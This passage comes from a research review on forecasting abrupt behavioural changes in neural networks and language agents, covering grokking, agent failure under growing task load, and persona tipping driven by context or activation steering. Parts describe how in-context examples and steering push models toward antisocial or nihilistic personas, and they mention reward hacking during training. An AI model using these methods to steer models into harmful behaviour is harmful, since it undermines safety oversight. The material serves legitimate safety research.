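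With weight decay, the layers still ended with 2 traps and 1 trap even though accuracy dropped only slightly, so the presence of traps does not show how bad the damage is. The exponent is also less reliable on modular addition, where it rose above 2 during the collapse instead of falling below it. The traps did mark the collapse better than the weight norm and three other measures, which changed during grokking but gave no clear sign of the later failure. Prakash and Martin did not test whether removing the traps during training would prevent the collapse.

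### What the weight norm and settings already predict

The weight norm is a hard baseline to beat because it affects when generalization occurs. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) holds the norm at different levels during training and measures how the delay changes. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width grokked at similar norms, with a standard deviation of about 15 percent.

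The weight norm alone is not sufficient for generalization, however. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes networks that generalized after extra training on the structure of the task. When the experimenters forced ordinary networks to follow the same weight norms over training, none of the 15 generalized. The norm also changes differently across experiments. It fell before grokking in the networks of equal width, but rose and then leveled off in the runs of Truong and colleagues.

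An even simpler forecast uses only the training settings. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) fitted a formula for grokking time to 384 configurations of networks learning modular arithmetic, using network width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay. The formula explained 73 percent of the variance. Doubling the data led to generalization about four times sooner, while doubling the width led to it only about 1.2 times sooner. An indicator measured during training is worth using only if it improves on a forecast like this, for example by showing which of several runs with identical settings will generalize first.

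### Variance, autocorrelation and recovery

Unlike variance and autocorrelation, these structural indicators describe the network or the landscape around it at one point in training, as the local learning coefficient does in the gridworld studies. They could change independently of how quickly the system recovers from perturbations.

A few studies come closer to the classical indicators. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) measures how much results vary when random parts of the network are switched off. This variance has a local maximum during grokking, which is too late for a warning unless the rise toward it is recognizable. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) uses a statistic to look for a pattern in the recorded weight norm. With most settings of the method, a brief dip in this statistic was deeper in every grokking run than in any control run.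 The test was retrospective, so it does not show that someone could recognize the dip in time.

Ordinary autocorrelation would be hard to interpret here. Truong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which together shrink every weight by 0.1 percent per step. In a direction where the training loss is flat, only this shrinkage removes a disturbance, and reducing the disturbance by a factor of 2.7 takes 1,000 steps. Weights recorded every 100 steps would therefore have an autocorrelation of about 0.9 in that direction, however far away generalization was. Without weight decay, nothing would remove the disturbance and the autocorrelation would approach 1, so the controls that never generalize would look closer to a tipping point than the runs that do.

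None of these studies disturbed a network during the long plateau and measured how long it took to recover. Wang, Ying and Kanamori came closest. They disturbed networks with equal amounts of noise and found that the networks deviated about three times as far over a short period when the residual was high. This shows greater sensitivity but doesn't establish slower recovery, because any period of rapid change could have the same effect. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* compares copies of a network made at different times and finds that copies made later drift apart more slowly. It likens this to a glass, in which movement slows with age. This kind of slowing can occur without an approaching bifurcation.

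The two-copy test described earlier would take a manageable amount of compute here, with pushes at several points on the plateau and a comparison of the copies' predictions on new examples. Runs without weight decay would be poor controls, for the reason given above. Tasks on which models never generalize at the same weight decay, like the two in Xu's study of modular arithmetic, would be better controls.

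### Three explanations of the jump

One explanation treats grokking as an optimum switch. A network can contain one circuit that memorizes the training examples and another that generalizes. If the generalizing circuit can produce the same answers with smaller weights, weight decay eventually favors it. As with other optimum switches, recovery from perturbations does not necessarily slow beforehand. This explanation does not cover every case, because Prakash and Martin also observed grokking without weight decay.

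Ping Wang instead treats grokking as a critical phenomenon, in which training brings the network to a point where small changes spread through it at every scale. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) similarly suggests that training near a critical point can produce long delays followed by sharp changes. If the delay reflects critical slowing down, the network should recover from disturbances more slowly as generalization approaches. The avalanche measurements do not test this, and a sharp rise in accuracy fits the other explanations equally well.

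The third possibility is that the network improves gradually, but test accuracy doesn't reflect the progress because it counts only fully correct answers. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) mathematically models a network that quickly fits its training data and then slowly learns the feature that matters for new examples. The best direct evidence comes from Truong and colleagues. Networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as waves, and a score for this wave structure rose from about 0.25 to 0.62 during the plateau, while test accuracy barely improved. In the perceptron that never generalized, the score stayed near 0.05 even though entropy collapsed.

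For modular addition, gradual build-up therefore has the strongest support, though it is compatible with a switch, because the generalizing circuit could grow slowly and then take over quickly. Gradual build-up also suggests that measuring the useful structure itself and extrapolating its growth would give better warning, much as one can extrapolate the early growth of reward hacking. This requires knowing what structure to look for. Researchers worked this out for modular addition by analyzing the internals of trained networks, but nobody has done so for most tasks that agents perform.

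## Language agents under growing task load

In grokking, test accuracy can hide gradual progress because it counts only fully correct answers. A language agent's success rate has the same weakness, so the sharp drop near size 14 in Song and Cai's puzzle study is hard to interpret.

### The tasks and the agent

Song and Cai varied two control parameters. State size is the number of things the agent has to track. State dependency measures how many conditions must hold before an action is valid. They built three simulated environments:

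- In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order.
- In GraphNav, it walks through a building to a target room, and some doors need keys or switches.
- In ToolDAG, it calls software tools, each of which needs the output of earlier calls.

The agent calls the language model three times per step. The first call picks an action using a written record of the world, the second updates the record, and the third checks the action but cannot stop it. Because the simulator tracks the true state, Song and Cai could compare the record with it at every step.

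The main grid combined sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6, giving 16 settings with 100 runs each. A drop in success between neighboring settings counted as a cliff only if it was significantly larger than 30 percentage points, at the 1 percent level. A fall from 100 to 59 percent would just pass, before any correction for multiple tests.

### Where the agents fail

Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every instance of the puzzle at size 5 and none at size 20. At size 10, it succeeded less often as dependency rose. In GraphNav, size and dependency both mattered, so the boundary ran diagonally across the grid. In ToolDAG, higher dependency reduced success even at size 5.

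In finer scans of the puzzle with dependency held at 1, the boundary was 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, compared with about 14 for Haiku. GPT-4o mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, had the highest boundary, although Song and Cai write that stronger models reach it later. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) likewise found no consistent relation between model size and the point at which models fail at logic problems. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to its boundary.

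Whether tracking gets worse as load grows also depends on the task. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), two models with around 70 billion parameters kept track of people and things in stories almost perfectly at every level of complexity tested, while human accuracy fell steeply. Other kinds of tracking get worse gradually. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) describes a test in which models see repeated updates to the same items and then recall the latest values. Accuracy declines log-linearly toward zero as updates accumulate, and most errors are old values.

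### A warning two steps ahead

Song and Cai count the agent's record as failed when its agreement with the true state, averaged over a short window of steps, drops below one half. Among failed runs near the boundary, the record failed before the first invalid action in 71 to 78 percent, depending on the environment and model. The two happened at the same step in 22 to 26 percent, and the invalid action came first in at most 3 percent. The median lead was two steps for every combination of environment and model.

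For Haiku in the puzzle, average agreement fell from 84 percent three steps before the first invalid action to 68, then 51, then 39 percent at the action itself. The average would fall in the same way if each record failed in a single step but at different times in different runs, so these figures do not show that individual records decay gradually.

These figures come only from failed runs, so they give no false-alarm rate. Some successful runs may also have had a bad record at times. The measurement also requires the true state, which is rarely available outside a simulator. A monitor could instead check the record against what the agent has observed.

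Logs often contain evidence of a mistake before the failure is visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original mistake came 18 percent of the way through the median run, and the failure became visible a median of 67 percent of the run later. In 72 percent of runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. These results suggest much longer lead times than two steps, but Claude had the benefit of hindsight. The paper also cites data in which failure predictors looked accurate mainly because they compared runs of different tasks. For runs of the same task, early predictions were barely better than chance.

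Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose an alarm that works without knowing the correct answers. It measures the entropy of an agent's tool calls over five steps and goes off when the entropy is high and has just risen sharply. This catches agents that switch between tools without a plan. But when an agent repeats a single call, the entropy is zero, so the alarm would miss one of the failures it is meant to catch.

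All these warnings concern a run already under way. A different kind of warning would predict the agent's failure at size 15 from runs that still succeed at size 13. The success rate is little help here because it barely changes until the boundary is close. Even 100 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

One possible warning signal is how much a model reasons. According to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reasoning models write more as puzzles get harder, but begin to write less near the point where their accuracy collapses. An experimenter could track the amount of reasoning from one setting to the next without knowing the right answers. But the downturn nearly coincides with the collapse, so it may come too late to serve as a warning. In Song and Cai's environments, a better signal might be how often the record goes wrong in successful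 runs and how long the agent takes to correct it.

### How strong is the evidence for a transition?

In a pilot, Song and Cai tested each environment on two models, with 10 runs per level. They chose the puzzle for the main test because it was the only environment where success changed steadily with dependency, followed the same trend in both models, and dropped by at least 20 points between two levels in each model. With 10 runs, 20 points is a difference of two successes. If the true success rate were 50 percent at two neighboring levels, a drop that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. However, the pilot varied dependency, while the clearest drop in the main test came from varying size, so this selection cannot fully explain the result.

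The spacing of the grid is a bigger problem, since each size is twice the one before. Suppose success declined smoothly from 90 percent at about size 10 to 10 percent at about size 20. The grid would show a drop of nearly 80 points between neighboring settings, which easily passes the test for a cliff. The finer scan narrows down where the drop occurs, but the location alone does not show whether the drop is abrupt or smooth.

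The 40-step limit could also cause a sudden drop in performance. If larger puzzles need more moves, even a perfect tracker would run out of steps at some size. A program that solves each puzzle in the fewest possible moves would show how many steps the limit leaves to spare.

The four models date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer among the strongest, which affects where the boundary lies today more than whether one exists.

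### Compounding errors

Song and Cai argue that if errors simply accumulated, success would decline gradually as tasks got harder. This is not necessarily true. If a task takes N steps, each succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent never recovers from an error, then

success rate = p^N

An agent with 99 percent reliability per step completes a 40-step task 67 percent of the time. At 95 percent reliability, the success rate falls to 13 percent, and at 90 percent, to 1.5 percent. A modest decline in per-step reliability can therefore look like a collapse in the agent's performance.

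Whether this explains the puzzle depends on how quickly the error rate grows with size. The table compares two possibilities, both chosen to give 50 percent success at size 14 over 40 steps.

| Size | Per-step error, proportional to size | Success | Per-step error, proportional to size⁵ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 78% | 0.01% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 61% | 0.3% | 88% |
| 14 | 1.7% | 50% | 1.7% | 50% |
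| 20 | 2.5% | 37% | 10.2% | 1% |

The first possibility does not fit, since Haiku succeeded every time at size 5 and never at size 20. Even if the number of steps also grew in proportion to size, success would be 92 percent at size 5 and 24 percent at size 20. The second possibility fits fairly well. It requires the error rate to rise very quickly but smoothly, without the agent crossing a bifurcation. Song and Cai are right that the simplest form of compounding cannot explain their results, but a steeper form can.

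Compounding looks different when the number of steps varies and reliability stays the same. Each added step then removes the same fraction of the remaining successes, so there is no plateau and no threshold. Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025), in *seqBench*, tested models on mazes with different path lengths L. They describe a collapse beyond a certain length, but they fit the success rates with

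exp(−L/L₀)

which declines from the first step. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, L₀ was 85.7, which corresponds to a reliability of 98.8 percent per step. Its success would halve with every 59 steps added, starting from the shortest paths.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested whether constant-reliability decay, a straight line or a threshold best fitted the results of nine models on four tasks. Constant-reliability decay fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, and the other eight looked more like a threshold. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 2 or 4 links, 87 percent of the time with 8, and 13 percent with 16. If reliability per link were constant, 87 percent at 8 links would imply about 76 percent at 16. Each setting probably had only about 15 runs, judging by the percentages, so chance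 may account for part of the gap. But Mittal also found that average accuracy per step in long runs fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last, so reliability was not constant.

### Scores that create jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the same arithmetic to question "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), they argue that many of the jumps come from the choice of score. If a larger model raises the chance of getting each token right from 60 to 90 percent, the share of fully correct five-token answers rises from 8 to 59 percent. The average number of wrong tokens per answer falls less sharply, from 2 to 0.5.

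"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family in two ways. Accuracy rose sharply with model size, but the number of token corrections needed fell smoothly. On a larger test set, small models that had seemed to get every answer wrong got some right. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores: exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

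Later work found jumps that persist under a different score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice tests with continuous scores, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with different random seeds can split into two groups, one that acquires an ability and one that doesn't. The share of models in each group changes continuously with model size, but a single series of increasingly large models can still show a jump. The split remained under a continuous loss.

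Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that some jumps are real. A jump that still appears under a better metric may not be a bifurcation, though. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an argument by Krakauer and colleagues that a performance curve cannot show whether an ability is emergent, because this requires identifying the mechanism inside the model.

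For agents, the simplest alternative to the success rate is partial credit. Khanal and colleagues score the weighted share of subtasks completed. This score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Song and Cai could plot the average agreement between the agent's record and the true state against puzzle size. The spread between runs would also help, because an average of 50 percent could mean that every record is half right, or that half the records are nearly perfect and the rest nearly useless.

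### When errors cause more errors

A loss of stability requires some form of feedback. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found one form, in which a model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words with numerical values and asked them to keep a running total, so the task required no planning. They then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were still vulnerable, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This feedback may therefore be weak in many current models. In a single-turn version of the task, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

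Agents can offset errors by correcting them. Wang, Wen and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Each step contaminates a clean run with probability 0.03 and turns a contaminated run into a failed one with probability 0.05. Raising the chance of correcting an error from 0 to 0.25 per step raises the chance of getting through 100 steps without failing from about 0.1 to 0.6. More accurate models do not always correct a larger share of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of three models in which the weakest corrected 26.8 percent of its own errors and the strongest corrected 16.7 percent.

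A simple equation shows how feedback and correction could produce a boundary. Let e be the share of the agent's record that is wrong, with time measured in steps:

de/dt = (q + c·e)(1 − e) − r·e

Here q is the rate of new errors, c is how strongly existing errors cause more, and r is the rate of correction. The table is based on q = 0.001, r = 0.3, and the assumption that larger tasks raise c.

| Feedback c | Share of the record that is wrong | Steps to halve a small disturbance |
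|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 20 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 6.5 |

If q were zero, errors would die out below c = 0.3 and persist above it, which is a transcritical bifurcation. Occasional new errors turn this sharp transition into a gradual crossover, but recovery still slows sharply near c = 0.3. At c = 0.2 the record is still 99 percent correct, yet the agent takes about twice as long to recover as it does at c = 0.1.

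### An experiment to separate the two accounts

Experimenters could first measure the agent's reliability at each step without letting errors build up. At every size from 5 to 20, they would replace the agent's record with the true state before each step, then count how often it chooses a wrong action or makes a wrong update. Multiplying the reliabilities across steps gives the success rate that compounding predicts. If reliability at size 14 were 99.5 percent, the predicted success rate over 40 steps would be 82 percent. An actual rate of 50 percent would then mean that errors make further errors more likely. If the predictions matched the actual success rates at every size, compounding would explain the drop, however steep it was.

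The puzzles should all need the same number of moves, since a change in length would confound the comparison. Each size should have several hundred runs. Resetting the record alone may not be enough, because the model could still see its earlier mistakes in the conversation. The experimenters would have to correct or remove those too.

The second step is to test recovery below the boundary. The experimenters could use the two-copy test described earlier, with one false fact in one copy's record as the push, and count the steps until the records agree again. If feedback causes the collapse, recovery should take more steps as the world's size approaches the boundary. But in a larger world the agent returns to each object less often, which delays correction even without feedback. The false fact should therefore concern an object that the agent will see again after a fixed number of steps.

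A longer run could test for hysteresis by adding objects one at a time until the record fails, then removing them. If the record stays wrong when the number of objects is well below the number at which it failed, even though the agent keeps seeing evidence that could correct it, the agent probably has two stable states.

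## Predicting when context changes a language model's behavior

A language model's context, the text it reads before it answers, can change its behavior even when the task gets no harder. For instance, a model that reads enough examples of answers in a certain character can start to answer in that character. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) predict how many examples this takes by fitting a curve to the model's measured behavior. Two physicists have instead tried to derive the timing of such changes from the geometry inside the model.

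### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Let p be the probability that a model's answer fits a target character. Bigelow and colleagues treat p as a degree of belief that is updated by Bayes' rule. The log-odds of p are then the sum of a prior, which reflects training, and the evidence in the context. An ideal learner would gain the same amount of evidence from every example that fits the character. Language models gain less from each additional example, so the total evidence from N examples grows as N^(1−r), with r between 0 and 1.

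Activation steering, which Elliott and colleagues used on their gridworld agents, changes the model's internal activity instead of its context. Here the steering vector is the difference between one layer's average activity on two contrasting sets of text, such as answers that fit the character and answers that do not. While the model works on a new question, the experimenter adds m times this vector to the activity in that layer. If the model represents the character along a single direction, each unit of m shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the context contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore interpret steering as a change in the prior. The two effects add:

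log-odds = b + a·m + g·N^(1−r)

Here b is the log-odds without examples or steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and g is the strength of the evidence. The change point is where the log-odds reach zero and p is 50 percent:

N* = (−(b + a·m)/g)^(1/(1−r))

Suppose b = −6, g = 1 and r = 0.5. Without steering, the behavior changes when √N = 6, at 36 examples. Steering of +2 moves the change to 16 examples, and steering of −2 moves it to 64.

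| Examples N | p without steering | p with steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |

### Five personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of yes-or-no questions about attitudes. Three sets were about antisocial personality traits, such as narcissism, and two were about nihilistic outlooks. Because each answer is a single word, they could read its probability directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples. They used 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and averaged over 100 randomly drawn contexts for each combination of length and steering strength.

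For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, and 0.97 for change points. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The formula also worked for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which changed its behavior after only a few examples. The correlations for probabilities are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the measured probabilities are close to 1. The change points are a harder test, although a correlation does not show how many examples the predictions were off by.

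The formula holds only for moderate steering. When Bigelow and colleagues steered much harder, p moved toward 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, even with many examples in the context. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### A steep curve without a loss of stability

The change is a crossover, because every combination of N and m gives exactly one value of p, and this value changes smoothly. In the case without steering, each additional example adds at most about 2 percentage points to p. Bigelow and colleagues describe the change as sudden, and it looks that way on the usual logarithmic axis, since doubling the number of examples from 32 to 64 raises p from 42 to 88 percent. However, the data are averages over contexts, so they would look smooth even if p jumped at a different N in each context.

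No state can lose stability here because the experimenters write all the examples, so the model's answers never affect its later context. In a conversation they would. In the derivation of Bigelow and colleagues, the evidence depends on the number of matching examples minus the number of others. If a share q of the examples match, the evidence is g·N^(1−r)·(2q − 1). Suppose the context consists of the model's own last 100 answers and steering is worth +2. The log-odds are then

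−4 + 10·(2q − 1) = 20q − 14

This is the same kind of feedback as in the earlier two-response model. It produces two stable states, one with almost no matching answers and one with almost all answers matching, separated by a border at q = 0.76. The feedback turns the crossover into a system with folds and hysteresis. This prediction follows from Bigelow and colleagues' formula but has not yet been tested, because they used only contexts in which every example matched.

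### Data from beyond the change point

For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 context lengths. To test a prediction, they left out two or three neighboring strengths and fitted the formula to the rest. Each fit still used at least 650 averages, many of them from contexts well past the change point. This shows that the formula can locate the change for a new steering strength after someone has observed many similar changes, but not that it can anticipate a change nobody has seen.

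It might still be possible to predict the change in advance, because the log-odds move steadily while p is small, as they do when reward hacking spreads during training. In the example without steering, measurements at 0, 4 and 16 examples give log-odds of −6, −4 and −2. These three values are enough to calculate b, g and r, and so to predict the change at 36 examples while p is still only 12 percent. The forecast is fairly sensitive to measurement error. If the last measurement were −1.8, the forecast would be 31 examples. A direct test would be to fit the formula only to short contexts and check its predictions for long ones.

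Counting examples works less well for ordinary text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate how happy or sad a story was after each sentence. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and the amount of evidence varied enormously with the text, so no simple function of the number of sentences would fit the ratings. But a linear readout of the model's internal activity predicted them well. For free text, tracking such a readout may work better than counting sentences.

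### Competition in an attention head

Neil Johnson and Frank Huo of George Washington University start from the attention head, the component that lets a language model combine information from different tokens. Their papers represent each token, or each group of tokens with a similar meaning, as a vector. The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point in similar directions. In the simplified head that Johnson and Huo (2025) analyze in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, each new output takes three steps:

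- The head takes the dot product of the latest token with every token in the context.
- It turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, using exponentials.
- It averages the tokens' vectors with these weights, and outputs the token whose vector has the largest dot product with the average.

Call the prompt A, a desirable output B and an undesirable output D. If the head begins by producing B, it switches to D after n* outputs, where

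n* = (A·B − A·D)/(B·D − B·B) · exp(A·B − B·B)

rounded up. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the prompt favors B over D. The bottom measures how strongly each B already in the context favors D over another B.

In their example, A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). Before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the prompt contributes 0.196 to B's lead over D, and each B in the context subtracts 0.074 from it.

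| Outputs of B so far | B's lead over D, before scaling | Prompt's share of the weight | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 41% | B |
| 2 | 0.048 | 26% | B |
| 3 | −0.026 | 19% | D |

The formula gives 2.65, which rounds up to 3. The head tips because only the prompt favored B, and the growing run of Bs dilutes the prompt. D then favors itself over B, so the output stays at D.

If the prompt favors D from the start, the head produces D immediately. If B·D is smaller than B·B, each B strengthens B's lead and the head never tips. B·D can exceed B·B only if D is the longer vector, so similar meaning alone is not enough for a delayed change. In the example, D has length 1.00 and B has length 0.82.

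This change is closest to an optimum switch, because the highest-scoring output changes when its lead over the next output crosses zero. It involves no slow recovery, but someone who could measure the lead would see it shrink beforehand.

Johnson and Huo (2025) first published the formula in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, where a simulated attention head tipped after 10 outputs, exactly as calculated. This agreement confirms the algebra, because the formula and the simulation use the same equations. They also used the formula to argue that politeness makes no difference, since the dot product of words like "please" with either kind of answer is close to zero.

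### What counts as desirable

In the simulated heads, "good" and "bad" are only names for two vectors, so swapping the names turns a change for the worse into a change for the better. In a real model, the two terms must be defined. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) chose six phrases for each kind of answer to a question, such as statements that the Earth is round or flat. They ran the phrases through the model and averaged its activity in the next-to-last layer to get the vectors B and D.

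The result can depend on the choice of phrases. Resampling the six phrases produced uncertainty intervals that included zero for many combinations of model and question, so even the predicted direction was uncertain in those cases. Negation also causes errors, because a negated statement such as "The Earth is not flat" contains nearly the same words as the statement it denies.

In a separate check, Claude and human readers classified the sentences that the models wrote. They counted a sentence as undesirable if it was incorrect, harmful, off-topic or degenerate. Small models like GPT-2 often drift off topic or repeat themselves, so their output can count as "tipping" in this check without being incorrect or harmful. A company worried about dangerous advice would need a narrower definition.

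### Tests on full models

The study tested six models with 124 to 410 million parameters on three loaded questions, about the shape of the Earth, vaccines and hurting people. The formula correctly predicted whether the change would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases. Always answering "immediate" would have been right in 13 cases, three fewer than the formula.

Johnson and Huo (2026) report in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* that adding a seventh model, Pythia-12B, brought the score to 19 out of 21. They compare this score with a coin flip. If "immediate" were again right 72 percent of the time, a guesser with that success rate would score 19 or better about 4 percent of the time. The 4 percent figure still overstates the evidence because it assumes independent results, although they come from related models answering the same three questions.

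A more serious problem is that the prediction and the outcome overlap. Johnson and Huo predict an immediate change if, after one generated token, the model's internal state has a larger dot product with D than with B. They record one if the same inequality holds after the same token, so agreement on these cases is nearly automatic. The sentence check is more informative, but it is mainly evidence that the dot products reflect meaning. It agreed with them in 16 of 18 cases, and both disagreements involved negation. When the change is immediate, there is also no good behavior to monitor beforehand, and too few cases were delayed to show whether n* gives the right number of outputs.

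The evidence from large chatbots is indirect, because outsiders cannot read the internal activity of closed models. Johnson and Huo analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of undesirable content earlier in a conversation predicted undesirable replies (odds ratio 4.7) better than the user's latest message did (2.7), and the conversation's length had no clear effect. They argue that only an account like theirs fits this pattern, but the mix of earlier examples also matters under the belief formula. A still simpler explanation is that some conversations have more harmful subjects than others, and many earlier turns indicate the subject more reliably than one message does.

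### From one head to many layers

Large models have dozens of layers with many heads in each, as well as other components. Johnson and Huo tested a complete transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, with 50 sets of random weights. It tipped after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 for the simple head. But most of the block's attention weights were small random variations on the simple head's weights, so the test shows little about trained models.

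Huo and Johnson (2026) call the single-head model a massive over-simplification and, in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend it to any number of layers. The network still tips when the prompt's share of the final state falls to a critical value, which is 21 percent for the vectors above. Each added layer delays tipping by mixing in more of the prompt. The delay levels off, typically after about five layers, if attention in the deeper layers settles on a few tokens, but it grows without limit with depth if attention stays spread out. The single-head conditions for tipping can therefore apply to deep networks even though the single-head value of n* does not.

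The vectors also have to come from late in the network. In Pythia-12B, the early layers favored the correct answer about the Earth's shape and the late layers favored the wrong one. In an abstract for *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad*, Johnson and Huo (2026) describe the layers as amplifying the competition, with gaps up to 617 times as large in the next-to-last layer as in the first. But amplification alone would not reverse which answer is favored. The network has already done most of the computation that decides the answer by the time the formula applies.

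An outside test also suggests that no single head determines the model's output. Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, applied an earlier version of the theory to all 144 heads of GPT-2 on 20 factual prompts. The strongest correlation between a head's calculated preference and the model's output was −0.70, so that head tended to push against the model's answer. They consider this strong support for the theory, but if the heads were independent, the best of 144 would show a correlation this strong by chance about one time in ten. Removing that head hardly changed the output on the one prompt they tried, while removing a head with little predictive value changed it considerably.

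### The two formulas as forecasts

The belief formula needs a known target behavior, measured probabilities for the same model and, as tested so far, many observations of the change in behavior. The attention formula needs no record of failures, which would be a major advantage if it worked. But it needs access to the model's internal activity, and someone has to guess beforehand what the bad answer will look like. Neither formula can predict a behavior that nobody has defined.

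The belief formula predicts how many examples it takes to change a model's behavior. If it predicts 36 and p passes 50 percent at 20, or never does, the prediction has failed. The attention formula would fail if a model tipped at a different sentence than predicted, or tipped when the formula rules it out. Johnson and Huo treat an error of one output as within the expected accuracy, so predictions of 1 or 2 are hard to get wrong. A stricter test would fix the phrases in advance, have readers judge the outputs, and focus on questions where the predicted delay is long or infinite.

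The formulas also differ on the effect of desirable answers. If Johnson and Huo's attention formula predicts a delayed change for a question, we can add five desirable answers to the context by hand. In that formula, these answers count toward n*, so the model should tip five outputs sooner. In the belief formula, they are evidence against the undesirable behavior, so the model should tip later or not at all.

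## Locating boundaries by comparing a model's outputs

Both formulas for the effect of context require someone to name the new behavior in advance. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a way to look for any sudden change in what a model writes. The method is to vary one control parameter and find where the distribution of outputs changes fastest. The paper calls such a change a phase transition, using the term in its looser machine-learning sense.

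### The method step by step

1. Choose evenly spaced values of the control parameter T, and sample many short texts at each.
2. Pick a candidate boundary halfway between two neighboring values. Pool the L values just below it and the L values just above it.
3. For each sampled text x, use the model's own token probabilities to calculate how likely the text is on each side, P_left(x) and P_right(x).
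4. Calculate the distance between the two distributions.
5. Repeat this for every candidate boundary and look for peaks in the distance.

Arnold and colleagues compare several distances and mostly use one that works out to

D = ½ · Σ (P_left(x) − P_right(x))² / (P_left(x) + P_right(x))

where the sum runs over all possible texts. D is 0 if the two sides are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. If a model answers "yes" 10 percent of the time on one side and 90 percent on the other, D is 0.64.

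The third step makes the method practical for text. Almost every ten-token text in a sample may be unique, so counting texts alone could make two samples from the same distribution look completely different. For models that do not reveal their probabilities, Arnold and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two sides apart.

The method can locate a boundary only after the model has crossed it. The distance at any candidate point depends on outputs from beyond that point, and a peak is recognizable only once the distance has fallen again.

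### What the height of a peak means

When L is 1 and neighboring values are a small step δ apart, D is approximately F·δ²/4. F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution of outputs depends on T. For a behavior that occurs with probability p,

F = (dp/dT)² / (p(1 − p))

Suppose the behavior becomes more common along the curve

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(T − T₀)/w))

Its slope is p(1 − p)/w, so F = p(1 − p)/w². The table uses w = 0.1.

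| T − T₀ | Probability of the behavior | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 5% | 4.5 |
| −0.2 | 12% | 10.5 |
| −0.1 | 27% | 19.7 |
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 19.7 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 10.5 |

The peak lies at T₀ and has height 1/(4w²), so it shows where the behavior changes and how steeply. A height of 25 means w is 0.1 and the behavior goes from 10 to 90 percent over a range of 0.44.

The spacing of the grid limits how steep a change can appear. Since D is at most 1, the estimate of F is at most 4/δ². When grid values are 0.3 apart, this maximum is 44, which corresponds to w = 0.075. Any steeper change, including a true jump, could look the same.

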